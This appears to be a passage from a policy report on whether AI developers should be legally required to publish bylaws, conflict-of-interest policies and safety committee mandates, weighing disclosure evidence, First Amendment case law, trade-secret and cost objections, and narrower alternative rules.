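A duty to publish is useful only if people obey it. American law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on a public website, normally within a year of completion. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials that were due to report. Only 41% had reported on time, and 64% had reported at all. The Food and Drug Administration could seek fines of more than $10,000 a day, but it had not imposed any when the study was done.

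AI developers would probably comply better than trial sponsors do. There are so few frontier developers that a regulator could check all their websites in an afternoon. Developers would also mostly be posting existing documents, whereas trial sponsors have to prepare their results. In the trial study, companies complied more often than universities. But if the regulator never imposed a penalty, developers would have the same reason to publish late as trial sponsors do.

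Medical research also contains striking evidence that a public commitment changes what people later report. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large American trials on heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. The drop coincided with a requirement to register the main measure publicly before the results were known, which made it harder to pick a flattering one afterwards. Treatments had also improved by then, leaving less room for new ones to show a benefit, so registration may explain only part of the change.

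Requiring AI developers to publish their governance documents is useful because it creates a dated public version. If OpenAI had published its conflict-of-interest policy before Altman recommended Helion in 2022, it could not later have described the policy in whatever way best suited his conduct.

### How voluntary disclosure by AI developers has moved

The transparency index measures what AI companies disclose when few laws require it. Its researchers score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators.

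| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Highest score | Source of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers gathered public information |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies submitted reports |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers gathered the rest |

The rise in 2024 came largely from the researchers asking companies for reports. In response, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which suggests that they could have shared it earlier. The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret, because Wan and colleagues changed the indicators and added low-scoring companies such as xAI, which scored 14. But scores also fell at individual companies. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon lost between two and six. The changed indicators could easily explain the smaller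 losses, but those at Meta and Mistral are probably too large to be explained that way.

Only a handful of the 100 indicators concern governance. These cover the organisation chart, a body that reviews models before release, whistleblower protection and commitments to governments. None covers bylaws, board appointments or conflicts of interest, so a company could score 100 without disclosing who can dismiss its directors.

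The Future of Life Institute comes closer to the subject, but three of the four indicators in its governance section concern whistleblowing. The fourth covers whether a company's structure puts safety ahead of profit, not whether its governance documents are public. The table gives the reviewers' governance grades and the institute's scores for the quality of each whistleblowing policy.

| Company | Governance grade | Whistleblowing policy public? | Policy quality, out of 10 |
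|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | Yes | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | C | Yes | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | C- | No | 5.6 |
| Meta | D+ | No | 4.7 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | No | 0.5 |
| xAI | F | No | 1.0 |
| Mistral | F | No | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | F | No | 0.0 |
| Z.ai | F | No | 0.0 |

A low score may reflect secrecy rather than bad rules, because the institute gave no points where it found no information. It also could not verify what companies told it. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, whose staff helped write Not For Private Gain's assessment of OpenAI, so the two groups of critics overlap.

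Progress has been slow. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2025), OpenAI was the only company with a public whistleblowing policy. Eleven months later, two companies had one. Some companies have answered the institute's questions privately and then let it publish the replies. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) welcomed the fact that five leading companies took part in that winter's survey as a win for transparency. Five also answered in 2026, but xAI, which had supplied details of its whistleblowing rules for the winter edition, did not.

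Because the full text of the policies was published, the institute could compare them on 29 points. OpenAI got full marks, and Anthropic none, for both acknowledging a report within seven days and giving feedback within three months. The scores were reversed for letting investigators and anonymous staff exchange messages. Each company could fix these weak points by copying the other's policy. Outsiders cannot compare the companies' conflict-of-interest policies in this way.

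A good policy did not guarantee that a company would follow it, however. Reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had not treated whistleblowers in line with their own policies. They were harshest about Meta, which had enforced an agreement that barred a former employee from criticising the company.

OpenAI offers the closest thing to a direct test of whether publication changes an AI developer's behaviour. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that departing employees had to promise never to criticise OpenAI or risk losing equity they had already earned. Vox then published extracts from company documents, including incorporation papers signed by Altman that gave OpenAI broad powers over that equity. Altman said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Within about a week of the first story, OpenAI had released most former employees from the promise.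 That July, Anthropic publicly gave up similar clauses in its severance agreements. But the OpenAI documents were leaked, and they affected the savings of people whom both companies wanted to keep, so publishing a safety committee's mandate would probably not bring such a quick reaction.

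## The objections to a public duty, and the narrower rules offered in reply

Even if publication improved how boards behave, a court could strike down the law requiring it. Companies have challenged several disclosure laws in recent years, including one written for AI developers. Opponents of a duty to publish can also argue that governance documents contain secrets, that lawyers would remove their substance before publication, that small companies would bear the cost, and that real power lies outside the documents.

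### Forcing a company to speak

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts laws that force people to speak as well as laws that silence them, and it protects companies too. xAI relied on it when it sued over AB 2013, a California law that makes AI developers post a summary of their training data. The US Chamber of Commerce has used the same argument against climate disclosure. Courts apply one of three tests, which Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain for legislators:

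- **Strict scrutiny** is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The state has to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive.
- **Intermediate scrutiny** applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary.
- **The Zauderer test**, named after a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, applies to commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". They must be reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most laws pass.

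The parties argue mainly about whether a disclosure is commercial speech. The Supreme Court has described such speech as relating to "the proposal of a commercial transaction", as an advertisement does. Bylaws don't propose a sale, so a developer would have a serious argument that disclosing them isn't commercial speech.

In Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required charities to give the state's attorney general the names of their largest donors. The Court relied on freedom of association, which the First Amendment also protects. The state was supposed to keep the names private, but the Court objected that it collected them from tens of thousands of charities and hardly ever used them to investigate fraud. A state therefore can't assume that a disclosure rule is lawful just because only a regulator will read the documents.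 But the Court was protecting people who might be harassed for supporting a cause, and bylaws don't list donors. A register of directors' interests could raise the same problem if it covered their memberships and donations as well as their investments.

Courts are also wary of making companies condemn themselves. The SEC once required companies to investigate whether their products contained minerals that had financed war in and around the Democratic Republic of Congo. In *National Ass'n of Manufacturers v. Securities & Exchange Commission* (2015), a federal appeals court in Washington struck down the part of the rule that made some companies state that their products had not been found "conflict free". The court limited the Zauderer test to advertising and product labels, so a developer could cite the ruling against a duty to publish bylaws. However, the SEC rule made companies use the government's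 wording, which a duty to publish their own bylaws would not do.

AB 587, another California law, required large social media companies to post their terms of service and to report twice a year on whether and how they defined hate speech, disinformation and other contested categories. The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, recounts in its *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) that it objected to the law for making companies "speak against their will". Judge Milan Smith, writing for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) that the requirement to report on those categories probably failed strict scrutiny. A company's beliefs don't become commercial speech just because it has written them into a policy, according to a passage reproduced in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law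 (AB 587)* (2024), a post on Eric Goldman's blog.

That reasoning could protect a conflict-of-interest policy that expressed contested opinions, but most such policies contain rules about shareholdings and meetings. X Corp. did not appeal against the duty to post its terms of service. Smith also left open whether California could make companies report the text of their existing terms and describe any changes, so the case didn't settle whether a state can demand existing company documents word for word.

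Two later Ninth Circuit rulings are more helpful to supporters of publication. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), Judge Lucy Koh rejected a free-speech challenge to an Oregon law that requires drug companies to report their costs, profits and reasons for large price increases. The companies report to a state agency, which normally posts the reports online. Koh treated the reports as commercial speech and found that the law passed intermediate scrutiny. She also mentioned charities' tax returns as an example of reports that governments routinely collect and publish.

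Koh drew on a 2005 ruling in which another appeals court rejected a challenge to a law on pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that run drug plans for employers and insurers. The law required them to disclose conflicts of interest to their clients, which the court considered "routine disclosure of economically significant information". The ruling is probably the closest precedent for a rule about AI executives' conflicts, although those clients had contracts with the companies and the general public has no such contract.

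On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California climate laws. The majority let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). The majority applied strict scrutiny to requirements to report suppliers' and customers' emissions, which a company does not control, and to report how climate change might affect a company's business. The judges objected that the reports on business effects called for "subjective, value-laden judgments" on a contested subject, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026).

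The majority also rejected the argument that California should have covered only public companies. This matters for AI because the public can already read listed companies' bylaws. But the ruling was preliminary, and Judge Mark Bennett dissented in part. He reasoned that emissions figures do not become commercial speech merely because investors might find them useful, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*.

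xAI's case is still undecided. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013. Extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show that he considered the summaries commercial speech because they help customers compare models. He applied intermediate scrutiny but saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win later, for example by showing that the summaries were of little use to consumers. xAI appealed. At a hearing on 18 November the Ninth Circuit judges seemed sceptical of its case and cited the drug-price and climate rulings, as Atkins reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (2026). They do not appear to have ruled yet.

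### How a duty to publish bylaws would fare

Bylaws, along with most conflict policies and committee mandates, are probably on the safer side of the line the Ninth Circuit drew in the climate case. They contain facts about how a company runs itself, and publishing them doesn't require the company to take a position on AI risk. A law that made a developer explain why its board was well suited to prevent a catastrophe would be much closer to the climate-risk reports the judges rejected.

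The argument for requiring developers to publish governance documents is weak where it depends on a link to a transaction. A customer might reasonably want to know about training data because it affects how well a chatbot answers questions, but few subscribers choose a chatbot by the number of votes needed to remove a director. Investors care about voting rules, but a large investor in a private company can ask for the bylaws before it pays. Employees are a better example of people who need disclosure, because many accept shares as part of their pay and have much less power to demand the trust agreement or shareholder contract that limits the rights attached to those shares.

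A state would also need evidence that publication serves its purpose. In the climate case, the court credited studies that found companies reduced emissions by about 7% to 8% where they had to report them. Nobody seems to have done a similar study of AI developers' bylaws, and the research on charities and listed companies measures other things. California might therefore do better to say that it wants to inform employees, investors and customers than to claim that publication will prevent accidents.

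A narrow duty would be more likely to survive a legal challenge. In the xAI appeal, the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group, argued that governments should have substantial leeway to require useful information about commercial products (*Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*). The mandate of a committee that can block a product's release fits that description better than a quorum rule does. A law limited to documents about control, safety and conflicts would probably survive in the Ninth Circuit, but courts elsewhere might be stricter, and the Supreme Court could change the tests nationwide.

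### What is actually secret

xAI also told the court that AB 2013 would "eviscerate" trade secret protections, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). Training data is at least a plausible secret, because a competitor could copy a good source. But a company has to identify its secrets precisely enough to separate them from general knowledge in its field. xAI had not done so, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their own summaries without suing, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*.

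A developer would find it much harder to call its bylaws a trade secret. Under the Oregon definition that Koh quotes, a secret must offer an advantage over competitors who don't know it. A competitor gains nothing by learning how many days' notice OpenAI's directors need before a meeting. Other governance documents are more likely to contain information that deserves protection.

| Document | Trade secrets | Investors' terms | Personal data | Security details |
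|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bylaws | Very unlikely | Perhaps special voting rights | Hardly any | Very unlikely |
| Conflict-of-interest policy | Unlikely | No | Hardly any | Perhaps monitoring methods |
| Completed disclosure forms | Possibly, if they mention planned deals | No | Yes, including relatives' investments | Unlikely |
| Safety committee's mandate or contract | Possibly | No | Perhaps members' names | Possibly, if it describes test procedures |
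| Trust or shareholder agreement | Unlikely | Yes, such as prices, vetoes and rights to sell | Perhaps signatories' addresses | Unlikely |

The confidentiality objection is weakest for the bylaws and the conflict policy, the two governance documents that OpenAI would not give WIRED. Securities law lets companies redact contracts but not bylaws.

Investors' contracts are the hardest case, because an investor may have negotiated a veto on the understanding that nobody else would see it. The investor might argue that forced publication takes its property without compensation. xAI made a similar claim about its data, and Mondaq points out that AB 2013 also covers systems that developers released before the law existed. A legislature could reduce this problem by applying the duty only to contracts signed or amended after a certain date. It could also limit publication to the clauses on choosing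 directors and blocking decisions, and leave out the price of the shares.

Oregon's experience suggests that advance warning helps a disclosure rule withstand a property claim. The state's trade secret law had long allowed disclosure in the public interest. Judge Carlos Bea, who dissented from Koh on free speech, agreed with her that the drug companies' property claim failed. He thought the long-standing exception made it unreasonable for them to expect absolute secrecy.

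### Policies that lawyers write for publication

If lawyers know that journalists and opposing counsel will read a policy, they have good reason to make it vague. A developer could replace a detailed conflict-of-interest policy with a sentence saying that directors will "manage conflicts appropriately", and move the thresholds and procedures into an unpublished memo. Publication might then leave the directors with a worse policy than before, without showing the public how the developer handles conflicts.

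Bylaws are harder to make vague. A company can't hold an election without knowing who votes and how many votes are needed, and in a dispute like OpenAI's in November 2023, a vague rule would let both sides claim to have won. The objection is much stronger for conflict-of-interest policies, because a board can operate for years under a policy that requires almost nothing.

The best reply is to prescribe the questions a published policy must answer. A law could require the policy to state whom it covers, how large an interest must be to count, which stages of a deal a conflicted person must stay out of, and who can grant exceptions. A company could still decide to count only shareholdings of 10% or more, but readers could see that the threshold was high. The law would also have to cover any document that determines these points, whatever the company calls it. That definition would need care,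 or it could extend to every email in which a lawyer advises a director.

### Small developers and companies that might move

A ten-person company may have taken its bylaws from a template and have no lawyer to check each amendment. Posting an eleven-page document costs almost nothing, but the company would also have to decide what it may redact, keep the text current and answer a regulator's questions, and it could be fined for a mistake.

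Size thresholds address most of the objection about compliance costs. AB 587 exempted social media companies with annual revenue below $100 million, and California's emissions law applies only to companies with revenue above $1 billion. For a developer just above the $500 million threshold in SB 53, even a generous compliance budget of $500,000 would be 0.1% of revenue.

However, a revenue threshold can miss important developers. Safe Superintelligence raised billions of dollars without a product to sell. A company like that could develop a very capable model while remaining exempt. A threshold based on either revenue or money raised would cover such companies and still exempt the ten-person company.

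Some companies would also probably incorporate elsewhere if Delaware alone required them to file their bylaws. Elon Musk moved SpaceX's incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, soon after a Delaware judge cancelled his pay package at Tesla. California's recent laws are harder to avoid because they depend on where a company does business. AB 2013 applies to AI systems that developers offer to Californians, so a developer would have to give up its Californian users to avoid it.

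Foreign developers are a harder problem, since a state would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American office. Opponents can fairly say that the rule would apply mainly to American companies. But publishing bylaws doesn't slow research, so those companies would lose little if a foreign competitor ignored the rule.

### Power that the documents don't show

Someone relying on OpenAI's bylaws in November 2023 would have expected the board to win its dispute with Altman, but employees and investors had more leverage. Published documents could even mislead people if a company dominated by its founder appeared on paper to have a strong, independent board.

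The formal rules still affected the outcome. Altman's supporters had to negotiate with the directors, and Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman, kept his board seat. Formal powers matter more when the two sides are evenly matched or end up in court.

This objection is a reason to ask for more than the documents, such as a record of how a safety committee has used its powers. Zico Kolter's testimony about two requests for delay is better evidence of his committee's influence than its mandate alone would be.

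### Six narrower rules

The table lists six rules that fall between full publication and no duty at all. A legislature could adopt one or combine several.

| Rule | Objection it mainly answers | What it gives up | Where something similar exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| File the documents with a regulator only | Confidentiality | Any check by people outside the agency | New York's ownership statements; California's copy of OpenAI's committee contract |
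| Have an independent auditor check them | Confidentiality, and the gap between paper and practice | The public's chance to read the wording for itself | Illinois's AI audits from 2028; California's emissions reports |
| Publish them with justified redactions | Confidentiality | Anything the company removes, including by overclaiming | SB 53; Oregon's drug-price law |
| Publish them or explain why not | Burden, especially for unusual structures | Documents from companies that prefer to explain | Britain's code for company boards, in a looser form |
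| Exempt companies below a certain size | Burden | Documents from small but capable developers | SB 53; AB 587; California's climate laws |
| Announce every amendment | Burden, if it replaces full publication | The original text, unless the company publishes that too | Securities law; SB 53, for safety frameworks |

Filing with a regulator also has a legal advantage. Koh gave several reasons for treating reports to an agency more leniently than statements a company must make directly to the public, although she did not need to settle the point. She also cited a 1988 case in which the Supreme Court suggested that a state could itself publish the financial forms that professional fundraisers file. A law could therefore require developers to send their bylaws to an agency, which would post them. Readers would get the same text as from the company's website, and the state would have a somewhat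 better defence in court. The state could still lose, because the Ninth Circuit has applied strict scrutiny even to confidential reports when they required contested judgments.

If the agency keeps the documents confidential, oversight depends on how closely it reads them and, as California's subpoenas to OpenAI suggest, on how fully the company cooperates.

An auditor can check things that documents can't show, such as whether an executive with a conflict of interest left the meeting. California's emissions law already requires third-party assurance, according to Mondaq's *District Court Rejects First Amendment Challenge To California Climate Disclosure Requirements*. But auditing an emissions figure is easier than deciding whether a director is independent. If an auditor reported only that the board complied with its own definition of independence, readers would still need to see that definition.

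Someone needs to check companies' redactions. By May 2020, drug companies had made 4,865 trade secret claims in 1,112 reports to Oregon, or more than four per report. The total had passed 10,500 by December 2023, according to figures the industry's trade association gave the court. As of the 2025 ruling, the state had never published anything a company had claimed as a trade secret. Some of those claims were surely valid, but a company has little reason to limit its claims if nobody challenges them. Because there are so few frontier developers, an agency could review their redactions in advance, as the IRS does for charities' trade secrets.

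A publish-or-explain rule suits a company with a good reason for secrecy, but it invites the kind of stock explanations that British companies gave. It also makes the free-speech problem slightly worse, because a company that explains itself has to write a new statement rather than publish existing bylaws. Oregon can make drug companies explain why they raised a price, so a state could probably make a developer explain briefly why it withheld a document. It might not be able to make the developer justify its whole structure against the state's idea of good governance.

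Requiring companies to announce amendments would probably burden them least. It would have revealed xAI's loss of benefit-corporation status within days instead of after fifteen months. But an announcement that "section 4.2 now requires six votes" is of little use to someone who has never seen section 4.2, so the rule works best if the company has already published the full text.

### A redacted conflict policy with a yearly list of recusals

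Suppose a private developer with revenue of $3 billion must publish its conflict policy and, each January, a list of the previous year's recusals. The policy covers directors and executive officers, along with investments held by their spouses and family offices. An interest counts if it is worth more than $100,000 or exceeds 1% of the other company. A conflicted person must withdraw before negotiations begin, unless the audit committee grants an exception and records its reason. The developer blacks out one paragraph and says the redacted text describes how compliance staff monitor personal trading accounts.

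The first list has four entries.

| Matter | Declared interest | What the person did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity contract | The chief executive owns 30% of the supplier | Introduced the supplier, then withdrew | Audit committee approved the contract |
| Chip purchase | A director owns 0.01% of the supplier, worth $3 million | Withdrew from the start | Board approved the purchase |
| Data licence | The president owns shares worth $40 million | Negotiated the terms under an exception | Board approved the licence, citing his knowledge of an earlier dispute |
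| Name withheld until the deal is announced | A director sits on the other company's board | Withdrew from the start | No decision yet |

Readers would learn that the chief executive had introduced a supplier he partly owned, which the policy allowed because negotiations had not begun. Critics could then argue about whether the rule was too weak without guessing at the facts. The chip purchase appears only because the policy has a dollar threshold as well as a percentage one.

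A list of recusals alone would omit the data licence, because the president did not stand aside. This is a serious flaw, since an executive who took part in every conflicted decision would have no entries, just like one with no conflicts. The law would therefore have to cover exceptions and every declared interest in a matter the person worked on. It would also have to limit how long names could be withheld, perhaps to twelve months, so that a company could not hide an abandoned deal forever.

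The list would be fairly safe from a free-speech challenge, because it would contain facts about the company's own dealings and no opinions about AI. It would also take little work to produce, since a properly working audit committee would already have the information. Relatives' names and the rest of each executive's portfolio would stay in the private disclosure forms.

The list would still miss undeclared interests. An auditor could look for them by checking the developer's hundred largest suppliers against share registers and the executives' private forms. The developer could then publish the number of undeclared interests the auditor found and add each one to the list.
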